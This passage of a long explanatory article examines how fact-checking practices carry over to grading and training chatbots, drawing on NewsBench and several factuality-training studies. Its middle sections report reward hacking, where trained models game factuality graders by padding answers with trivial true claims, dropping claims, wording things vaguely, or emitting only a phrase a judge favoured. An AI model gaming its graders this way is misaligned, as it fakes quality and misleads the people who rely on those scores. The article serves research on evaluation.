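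Much of this comes from research on websites and news articles, so a developer should test it on chatbot claims before relying on it. One group of raters should use the new instructions and another the old ones on the same claims. The developer can then compare how many errors each group catches and how many correct claims it wrongly flags.

### NewsBench

Forum AI went further and built a system for turning experts' judgements into instructions. *NewsBench* describes how it did this for political news. Forum AI sells evaluations, so it has an interest in showing that its method works.

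Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders explained in interviews how they judge political information. Forum AI turned their answers into guidelines. Specialists then practised applying the guidelines, and Forum AI revised the wording until agreement stopped improving. The specialists labelled examples independently, and a senior expert settled any remaining disputes.

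Forum AI then wrote instructions for AI judges and compared the judges' verdicts with the experts' labels. Where the judges and experts often disagreed, an AI coding agent suggested changes to the instructions. The final test used examples that had not been used in this process.

Refining the guidelines seems to have helped specialists classify sources more consistently as, for instance, scholarly, journalistic or commercial. Their agreement rose from an alpha of 0.74 to 0.82. New specialists who hadn't helped develop the guidelines reached 0.83 on different examples. That is better evidence that the wording was clear, since people who helped write a rule may agree because they remember the discussion.

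| Judgement | Experts' agreement during development | Experts' agreement on the final test | AI judge's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Which way a biased answer leans | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

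Experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth, probably because Forum AI gave them a flowchart for neutrality, with separate rules for different kinds of question, and they could judge it largely from the text. To judge whether a claim was true, they had to find evidence and decide how much was enough.

The rule was to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous. When experts disagreed, it was mostly about how strictly to apply this rule. One disputed claim was that "most states openly say" the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and disagree about whether they were enough to count as "most states".

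An alpha of 0.39 is low, but it can occur even when experts agree on most claims. Forum AI made about 20% of the test claims unsupported. If each expert marked 20% false, an alpha of 0.39 would mean they agreed on about 80% of the claims.

### How good was the AI judge?

The judge's average scores imply that it matched the experts' final labels on about 74% of the claims. Marking every claim true would have matched about 80% but caught no errors. The judge caught roughly three-quarters of the false claims but also rejected about a quarter of the true ones, so around half of its "false" verdicts contradicted the experts.

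A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a meaningful ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Forum AI concludes that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, including those the experts had already agreed with.

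That figure overstates how well the judge did, because it counts ambiguous claims in the judge's favour. Under Forum AI's rule, an ambiguous claim should be labelled "true", so many of the "defensible" flags would still be mistakes. The review also doesn't cover false claims that the judge accepted. It shows that some of the experts' labels were wrong, and a developer who treated those labels as final would have trained the judge to miss real errors.

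Forum AI used the judges to grade four models' answers to 3,135 prompts. The results are for the versions available on 10 May 2026.

| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | False claims | Neutral answers | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% | 74.8% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% | 83.0% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% | 82.2% | 81.5 |
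| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% | 70.1% | 73.7 |

Claude had the best sources but a false claim in 41% of its answers, while ChatGPT had weaker sources and far fewer false claims. A rater therefore shouldn't judge an answer's accuracy by the quality of its sources alone. Grok had slightly more answers with errors than Claude but a lower share of false claims, partly because its answers contained more claims and so more chances for a mistake.

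I would treat ChatGPT's lead with some caution. The judge that checked the claims was built from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had the best factuality score. A judge may get the same facts wrong as the model it is checking, and so miss the model's errors. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would show how much this affects the scores.

It is also hard to tell how many of the errors in the table are real. The judge rejected about a quarter of the true claims in the final test, yet flagged at most 4.3% of all claims in ordinary answers. The test claims must have been much harder than usual, or the judge must have worked differently, so nobody can use the test results to correct the error rates. Forum AI could settle the question by having experts check a random sample of each model's flagged claims.

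### One label or all the votes

*NewsBench* settles each dispute with a single label, a process called adjudication. This works well when the disagreement comes from a mistake. Suppose two raters call a claim about a law true, and a third calls it false after finding an amendment that the others missed. A majority vote would give the wrong label, and so would recording the claim as "two-thirds true". A senior checker can read the amendment and label the claim false.

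Adjudication also produces rulings that other raters can follow. If a senior expert decides that "most states" means more than half of all UN members, later raters don't have to debate it again. Without a ruling, a model's score for the same phrase may change from one day to the next.

Keeping every rater's vote matters most when another senior expert could reasonably have decided differently, because a single label would make the claim look settled. Aslett and colleagues could show that the effect they found was weaker on clear falsehoods only because they had kept every fact-checker's rating. Allen and colleagues found that a crowd did worse on articles the professionals disagreed about, which they couldn't have seen from final labels alone.

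Votes also help developers set a fair standard for new raters. Suppose three experts agree on 80 of 100 claims and split two to one on the other 20. A fourth expert with similar judgement might match them on the 80 but side with the majority on only about two-thirds of the rest, for a score of about 93%. A developer who demanded 98% would reject people who were as good as the experts.

A split vote may mean that a claim is uncertain or that some raters missed the evidence. Three rushed raters, for example, may disagree because two of them never opened the right page. Developers should therefore ask each rater for a reason and a source before deciding what a disagreement means.

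I think the best policy is to store the original votes alongside any final label, and to choose a remedy according to the cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone missed or misread evidence | Correct the label |
| The claim has two meanings | Rewrite the claim and have raters label it again |
| The rubric doesn't cover the case | Make a ruling and add it to the precedents |
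| Careful raters still weigh the evidence differently | Keep the votes and don't use the claim to pass or fail raters |

A developer may still need one answer in the last case, for instance when deciding whether to warn users about a drug. A senior specialist can make that decision while keeping the record of the disagreement.

### A training plan

The following plan combines these methods. The numbers are starting points, and a developer should adjust them after a trial.

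New raters begin with lessons in lateral reading and then label 40 claims that senior checkers have already settled. About half the claims should be false or unproven. If just 4% were false, as in many ordinary chatbot answers, a rater would practise on only one or two errors. The set should include a claim that used to be true, a quotation from a biased source and a false claim that many websites repeat.

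A trainer reviews each rater's searches and sources as well as the verdicts, because a rater can reach the right verdict from an unreliable page. Raters then discuss their largest disagreements, as Allen's fact-checkers did after their trial articles. Next, they label 40 new claims without discussion. If they still disagree often, the developer should check the rubric for unclear wording before blaming the raters.

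Senior checkers keep a searchable list of rulings to use as precedents. Each entry gives the claim, the decision, the reason, the date and an example they would decide differently. When they overturn a ruling, they tell every rater and relabel the affected claims.

In double labelling, a second rater checks every claim that the first rater marked false, plus a random 10% of the others. The second rater sees both kinds mixed together, without the first rater's verdicts. Checking the claims marked false removes false alarms, and checking the sample of others helps estimate how many errors the first rater missed.

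For example, suppose 10,000 claims include 440 errors, and raters catch every error but wrongly flag 5% of the true claims. The first rater would flag 918 claims, including 478 false alarms. If a second rater rechecked only the flagged claims, and their mistakes were unrelated to the first rater's, about 24 false alarms would remain. At three minutes per claim, the first round would take 500 hours and the second about 46. Real raters make some of the same mistakes, so more false alarms would remain in practice.

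**Escalation.** When two raters disagree, they read each other's sources and may change their labels, but their original labels stay on record. If they still disagree, the claim goes to a senior checker. Claims that need expert knowledge go to a specialist, and raters lose no pay or marks for passing them on. In the example, the two raters would initially disagree on about 500 claims. If a senior checker spent ten minutes on each, this would add about 83 hours, and the whole process would take about 35% longer than using one rater per claim.

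Senior checkers add a few claims with settled verdicts to each week's work to see whether raters' standards are drifting. Raters can challenge these verdicts too. If a rater finds better evidence, the senior checker corrects the verdict and any score based on it.

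## Turning a rating into a training reward

If a rater gets a verdict wrong in a test, the developer can correct the verdict and recalculate the score. But if the developer has already trained a model on that verdict, the mistake has also changed the model.

In rough outline, a model being trained on grades writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more likely. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average is 0.75, so the software makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, with the largest changes for the first and last. The process then repeats for thousands of other questions.

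A model can learn to exploit any weakness in its grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Journalists rarely face this kind of pressure on their verdicts. A politician may reword a claim after a bad rating, but newsrooms check relatively few claims, while even a small training run can use 16,000 graded answers.

### Learning from pairs of answers

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that used pairs of answers. A small model wrote ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, and FActScore graded each biography against Wikipedia. The ten biographies of each person make 45 possible pairs, and in each pair the one with the larger share of true claims became the preferred answer. The researchers then trained the model to favour the preferred answers, keeping 59 of the people for testing.

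For Meta's Llama-2 model, this training cut the average number of false claims per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised the number of true ones from 12.2 to 17.1. A second version of the training did not use Wikipedia. Instead, software turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and treated the claim as more reliable if the answers agreed. After this version, 85% of the model's claims were true, compared with 90% after the Wikipedia version and 70% before either kind of training.

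Tian and colleagues also paid people to count the errors, in case the model had only learned to score well on FActScore. The table shows the share of true claims for an older model, Llama-1.

| Task | Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58% | 85% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 67% | 92% |
| Medical questions | People | 66% | 84% |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53% | 81% |

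The improvement was real, but on medical questions it was 27 points when measured by FActScore and 18 when judged by people. The trained models also wrote in simpler, less conversational sentences, and one biography gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

Training on one kind of question may not help with others. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found that nearly all the pair-based methods it tested made biographies more accurate but did poorly on other types of question. The pairs also go out of date because they come from the model as it was before training.

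### Grading answers during training

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, avoids the second problem by grading new answers as training goes on. VeriScore does the grading, using Google Search for evidence. It used to take about two minutes per answer, but the researchers got this below five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They combined three scores:

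reward = true claims / (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + true claims) + μ × relevance

The first part is close to ordinary precision, the share of claims that are true. The second rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of good answers, then trained it with the reward on about 4,000 questions, with four answers each. They tried several weights and averaged the results over six test sets. In the last column, 50% would mean that a separate AI judge chose the new answers as often as the original model's.

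| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest precision also produced the answers the judge liked least. Chen and colleagues chose a reward combining precision and relevance for their main model. They didn't have people check its answers. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final score, although with different underlying models, so some of the gain could come from the model learning VeriScore's biases.

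An independent team got much weaker results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five training methods, including Chen's, and compared them on the same model and tests. None fully matched its published results, and none was clearly better overall than the untrained model. With Chen's method, precision on biographies rose by only about one point in the original set-up, and the number of true claims fell. In the shared comparison, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, fell from 42% to 23%.

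This isn't a decisive test of Chen's method, because Amatya and colleagues trained for only a tenth as long and adjusted only a small add-on to the model. But a developer shouldn't assume that using the method will reproduce the published gains.

Other researchers have changed what they reward. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also checks the sentences in a model's reasoning and adds their average score to the reward for a correct answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two rewards, a binary one and one that varies with the VeriScore result.

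### Padding

As with the answer about PolitiFact's owner, a model can raise its score without correcting any mistakes. Adding ten safe, trivial claims, such as "Paris is a city", to a ten-claim answer with one error lifts the score from 9/10 to 19/20.

When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail without relevance, the model added general true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

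The reward formula helps explain why relevance stopped some of this. Padding the ten-claim answer raises the first part of the reward from 9/11 to 19/21, a gain of about 0.09. With μ at 0.1, the answer loses 0.1 if the padding makes the judge prefer the original model's answer, which outweighs the gain. With λ also at 0.1, the extra detail adds another 0.07, so padding raises the total reward even after that loss. That fits the drop to 45.7% in the last row of the table.

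Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by their version of Chen's model. The reward rose with the number of such claims, but their short training run doesn't seem to have taught the model to add more of them, since they were at least as common with the other methods that produced full-length answers.

Researchers have tried other remedies:

- *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, merges claims that repeat each other and applies a form of importance weight. The weight depends on how closely a claim matches the answer's sentences, which isn't the same as how much a patient needs it.
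- *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts points for excessive length.
- *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives credit for supporting details only if the final answer is right. Its average score was 59.0, compared with 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn that credit. Without the restriction, the model tended to list likely names from the documents it was reading.

The restriction in *LongTraceRL* is probably the easiest to apply to a factual question with one main answer. Under it, a chatbot that names the wrong owner of PolitiFact can't make up for the error by describing the newspaper's history.

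### Saying less

Precision also rewards leaving things out. If a model cuts the same ten claims to three true ones, its score rises from 90% to 100%.

Chen and colleagues warned about this, but it didn't happen when they rewarded precision alone. The average number of true claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The "+ 1" in the formula probably helped, because three true claims out of three score 3/4, or 0.75, while nine out of ten score 9/11, or 0.82. The number of true claims did fall, to 17.5, in the earlier stage, when they trained the model on whichever of ten sample answers had the highest precision.

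Amatya and colleagues saw a more extreme case with a method called FAITH. Its reward accepts an answer if the reference answer contains it, which favours very short answers. When they asked the trained model for biographies, it averaged 0.6 claims per answer. It had the highest precision in the comparison, but its answers were almost useless as biographies.

The obvious remedy is to reward detail, and a small reward worked in Chen's experiments. Adding it with λ set to 0.01 produced about four more true claims per answer and lowered precision by one point. When training on pairs of answers, the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by less than about 10%, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to prefer the shorter answer.

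### Vague wording

A model can raise its factuality score by being vague. "PolitiFact began some years ago" is much less likely to be wrong than "PolitiFact began in 2007." Suppose seven of an answer's ten claims are true. If the model rewrites the three false ones so vaguely that the software that splits the answer into claims drops them as uncheckable, the score rises from 7/10 to 7/7.

There is less evidence that models learn to do this. Neither Chen's nor Amatya's team reports whether training made the wording vaguer. The closest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study of models trained to satisfy lists of criteria. It examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 35% of these cases, the training judge treated something missing or unstated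 as present. In another 21%, it checked only that the answer was on the right topic. Training with such a judge does little to reward specific answers.

One remedy is to penalize vague claims. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge to give −1 to any claim that is "vague or general". This removes the incentive to be vague but may also punish honesty. A model that knows only that someone was born in autumn should say so instead of inventing a date. A better rule might give a claim supported by the evidence a small positive score if it is vague and a larger one if it is exact.

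### Lists of points to include

Graders can catch omissions by checking answers against a list of essential points. Training on such a list creates a new problem, because an answer can include every point and still contain errors the list doesn't cover.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using a fairly accurate judge, which agreed with stronger judges on about 92% of criteria. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of the questions, but judges comparing the answers without seeing the criteria preferred the original model's answer on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

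The criteria probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to whether it was correct or avoided something undesirable. The researchers didn't test whether different weights would fix the problem. The judges were all AI models, though they had roughly matched human experts when applying individual criteria.

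A developer who trains on essential points should therefore also check every claim the answer makes, including claims that aren't on the list.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at OpenAI, argues that common grading rules encourage models to make things up. Its argument begins with the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

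Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

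They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and using this rule:

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- minus t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 70% sure would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The paper's text gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, because the model that was 70% sure would then gain by answering.

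Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right.

| Scoring rule | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 60 | 64 |
| Kalai's rule, t = 0.75 | 60 | −44 |

Newsrooms already follow something closer to the second rule. A magazine that can't confirm a detail can leave it out, and readers won't know it was in the draft. Printing a false detail may lead to a correction or a lawsuit. Public fact-checkers can also skip a claim if they don't have enough evidence to settle it. But a chatbot can't always leave things out silently, because the user has asked a question. If someone asks for a drug's name and dose and the model is sure only of the name, it should say that it doesn't know the dose.

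### Objections to the rule

The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A wrong film date matters less than a wrong drug dose, and Kalai and colleagues accept that nobody can work out the real harm for every question and user. They propose stating the threshold openly so that a model can adapt to it. This works in a test, but ordinary users don't include a threshold in their questions, so the developer still has to choose one for them.

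The rule also has only three outcomes. It scores a slightly wrong date the same as an invented crime, and it has no separate score for a hedged answer such as "probably 2007". Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" but think it is better than grading answers only as right or wrong.

Long answers are even harder to score. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they say degrees of error would be more natural. A developer could instead apply the rule to each claim, with 0 for anything the model leaves out. But then ten trivial truths would earn ten points, which would reward padding again.

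The rule also needs an accurate judge. The *NewsBench* judge rejected about a quarter of the true claims in its final test. With a judge like that and t at 0.75, a true answer would earn 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, no more than abstaining. A harsh judge could therefore train a model to abstain from questions it can answer correctly.

Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for tests but don't report training a model with it. Others have trained models with similar rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

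Too much abstention is a risk, though. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above two-thirds. A weak model facing hard questions will rarely be that sure. KnowRL starts by training the model on examples, and in every run that skipped this stage, the model ended up refusing nearly everything. The same happened in the runs that used the learning rate from the published code.

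Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is. After training with *FLAME* (2024), a pair-based method, a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18% to 22%. But it also declined a few more questions, and its accuracy across all questions stayed at about 3%. Developers should publish both figures.

### How a judge's errors reach the model

Errors in labels matter less if they are random. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones, at random. A true claim then earns credit 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, so training still favours true claims, but more slowly.

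Suppose another judge is wrong about only 5% of claims but always accepts invented awards. Its overall error rate is lower, yet a model can earn credit by adding an invented award to every biography. As the model does this more often, the judge's error rate rises above the 5% measured before training.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reaches a similar conclusion. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% without errors. In another, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

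Random errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one Llama model's training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on programming tasks, where reversing all the test results for up to 20% of the groups of answers lowered scores by about one point or less on average, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Replacing the tests with a small AI judge lowered the best score from 0.90 to 0.70, while a larger judge reached 0.87. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that a judge's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training would go.

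Errors in factual labels are unlikely to be random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real errors as often systematic and ambiguous, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that labels written by AI can carry consistent biases. If a judge accepts the same myth as the model it grades, the model is rewarded every time it repeats the myth. One checker's habits can also bias the reward. For example, if a checker rejects claims that official documents don't cover, the model can learn to leave out true ones.

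Mahmoud and colleagues show how a lenient judge's mistakes can grow during training. They trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge that wrongly accepted about 10% of criteria. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. Stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The training score kept rising, but on a separate medical test the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the more accurate judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

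Factuality judges can also be too harsh. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims they labelled the same way, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on those verdicts would lose reward for many true claims, probably including obscure ones that are hard to find on the web. But in Wan and colleagues' tests, VeriScore gave answers higher scores than human annotators did. The two studies used different answers and scores, so a developer can't assume that a judge will be consistently lenient or harsh.

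It is therefore safer to measure a judge's errors on the model's own answers before and during training. People or a different judge should check a sample of those answers, and their verdicts shouldn't feed into the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced a flawed checker with a perfectly accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate checker every tenth step was enough to make learning slow down rather than stall, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Few developers could afford human fact-checking that often.

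### Which newsroom lessons have been tested in training

Training studies have used several newsroom practices, usually in simplified form. Others have been tried only in grading.

| Newsroom practice | Where tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each claim against evidence | Training | Large gains in Tian's and Chen's studies, little or none in Amatya's |
| Supply quotations for the checker | Training | GopherCite's answers were easier to check but hardly more truthful |
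| Keep to the subject | Training | Chen's relevance reward reduced padding |
| Get the main point right | Training | *LongTraceRL* scored higher when details counted only with a right answer |
| Leave out what nobody can confirm | Training | Fewer wrong answers, but sometimes far too many refusals |
| Include the essential facts | Training | Mahmoud's model became more complete and less accurate |
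| Judge a claim as of a fixed date | Grading | Stating the date made little difference to AI judges |
| Say when the evidence conflicts | Grading | AI judges often picked a side anyway |
| Check the order of events | Grading | Zheng's method caught more misleading stories |
| Have a senior person settle disputes | Grading | *NewsBench* used it to produce final labels |

The label for unproven claims would be a good one to test next. A developer could train two copies of a model, scoring true claims 1 and false claims −3 for both. Unproven claims would score −3 for one copy and 0 for the other. The second scoring wouldn't penalize true claims that are hard to look up, and it still wouldn't reward inventing someone's private thoughts. Fact-checkers who hadn't written the rubric could then compare the two copies' answers.

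## Where newsroom methods fail for model answers at scale

A small team of fact-checkers could compare two copies of a model on a few hundred answers, but developers grade far more than that. Several newsroom methods stop working when there are thousands of answers.

### The cost of checking everything

Suppose a developer wanted people to check a test the size of *NewsBench*, which has about 12,500 answers with some 15 claims each. At $7.50 a claim, the rate for JSFactCheckBench, the bill would be:

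12,500 × 15 × $7.50 ≈ $1.4 million

That pays for one round of testing four models. At nine minutes per claim, the round would also take about 28,000 hours, or roughly 15 people working full time for a year.

Forum AI replaces about 500 of its prompts every month to keep up with the news. With four models answering each new prompt, fact-checkers would have another 30,000 claims to check every month, at a cost of $225,000. Checking the 16,000 answers from a small training run would cost $1.8 million at the same rates, and training would have to pause before each adjustment to the model until the fact-checkers finished.

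A large developer could afford this for an important release but not for every experiment. Difficult material would cost more. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written research reports, notes that checking one claim can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds of claims.

An AI judge is the obvious substitute for human fact-checkers, though someone still has to measure how often it is right. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that SAFE, the Google DeepMind method that checks claims with Google Search, cost $0.49 per answer. At that price, checking 12,500 answers would cost about $6,000. SAFE took nearly half an hour per answer, but a developer can run many copies at once.

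### Fewer fact-checkers, with less money

Newsrooms couldn't take on this work as they are. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, compared with 443 in its 2025 census (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler took a buyout in July 2025.

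Money is the main problem. In early 2025, Meta ended the American part of a programme that paid fact-checkers to rate posts on Facebook and its other platforms. Nearly 160 projects worldwide were taking part at the time. In an IFCN survey, participating outlets said Meta had provided an average of about 45% of their 2024 revenue. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that many of Meta's programmes abroad were still running in June 2026. Even so, three-quarters of the outlets in a later IFCN survey called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff the year before.

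Outlets that use a common tagging system published about 38,000 fact-checks in the first five months of 2025. At that rate, they would need about two years to publish as many fact-checks as there are claims in one round of the test above. Existing fact-checks can therefore cover only a small part of what chatbots write. This comparison isn't a fair measure of how fast fact-checkers could grade claims, because publishing a fact-check takes much more work than labeling a claim.

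AI developers could pay fact-checkers to grade chatbots. This would fit a suggestion from Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, who told fact-checkers at their 2026 conference that they could sell their services to insurers, pharmacists and clinics. But an outlet with one large customer may hesitate to publish bad news about it, and could collapse if that customer leaves. A shared fund that several developers pay into would reduce both risks.

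### No speaker to call

A reporter asked where a figure came from can remember the interview and find the notes. A language model answering without a search produces each word from patterns it learned in training, with no record of which documents they came from. If a user asks for the source, the model writes its reply in the same way and may name a report that doesn't exist. A grader should therefore check the explanation as a new set of claims rather than accept it as evidence of how the first claim arose.

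A model can also give a bad reason for a correct conclusion. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge 47 news stories that it had written from false prompts. It reached the right verdict and gave a reason for 35 of them, but 5 of those reasons were wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably reason better, but their explanations would still not be records of how they reached their verdicts.

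When a chatbot does search the web, the software around it can log every query, every page and the time of each visit, as a partial substitute for a reporter's notes. This log can prove that the model opened a page, but not that a particular sentence came from it. Onweller and colleagues instructed their models to do at least a set amount of searching and to cite pages in a set format, and many of the cited pages still didn't support the claims. Still, a citation gives the grader a page to start from, whereas an answer written from memory leaves the grader to find sources from scratch.

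### Answers that only one person sees

Fact-checkers can count how often people share a false post, but they can't do this with a chatbot's answer, which may also differ from one user to the next. Jacobson describes research by Hibrid.info, a fact-checking outlet in Kosovo, which gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice. The outlet found that even the user's location could affect the tone, language and narrative of the replies.

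Newsrooms also rely on readers to report mistakes. Thousands of people read the same sentence in a newspaper, and one of them may know it's wrong. People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they are less likely to notice a mistake. A user who does notice one can report it to the company, but other people who received the same wrong answer won't see a correction.

A developer can use its own records as a partial substitute for public reach, by counting how often people ask about each subject and testing the common ones more heavily. It could also use those records to send corrections to people who got a seriously wrong answer about, say, a drug dose. Outsiders don't have these records, so they have to ask the model questions themselves.

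Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe an audit of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 American election races. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. An audit like this can find errors that many users are likely to encounter, but it can't show how many people received them.

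### News that moves faster than labels

Yao and colleagues had two models write 92 news stories containing false details, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or a tennis final on the wrong date. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims from the stories by hand and asked the models to judge them. The models did better on national and international news than on local news, and better on lasting facts than on events.

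A story about an eruption "this morning" is hard to check because there may not yet be a page that contradicts it. When given search results, GPT-4 left fewer claims undecided but gave more wrong verdicts as well as more right ones. It tended to guess even when the search found nothing.

About a third of the prompts in *NewsBench* concern current events. Forum AI replaces prompts every month, which is a reasonable substitute for labels that stay correct. Another option is to give each label an expiry date, so that a rater rechecks a death toll after a day and a tax rate after a year. Neither method helps in the first hours of a story, when "not enough evidence" is often the only fair label.

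### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began studying those early hours by asking chatbots about false claims just before it published articles debunking them, and again afterward. A reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask, and staff put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Google's Gemini.

Full Fact's list of 39 major errors in the first five months contains 33 from before publication and 6 from after. Some entries cover several models that erred on the same claim. The table shows how many of the 33 earlier entries name each model.

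| Model | Entries before publication |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

These counts can't be turned into error rates because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. It also chose claims worth debunking, which are harder than ordinary questions.

Many answers improved after publication. Every model that had identified the fake picture of a Ryanair window as real corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when debunking a fake image of burning ambulances and a story about the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs. But five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro still dated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026. Grok withdrew a remark it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then incorrectly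 stated that he was not the mayor.

The citations suggest that the chatbots found the new articles by searching. The trial can't show how often the articles caused the improvement, because answers also change from day to day and other outlets may have covered the same claims. Full Fact could estimate how often answers change without its help by asking each question twice, a few days apart, before publishing its article.

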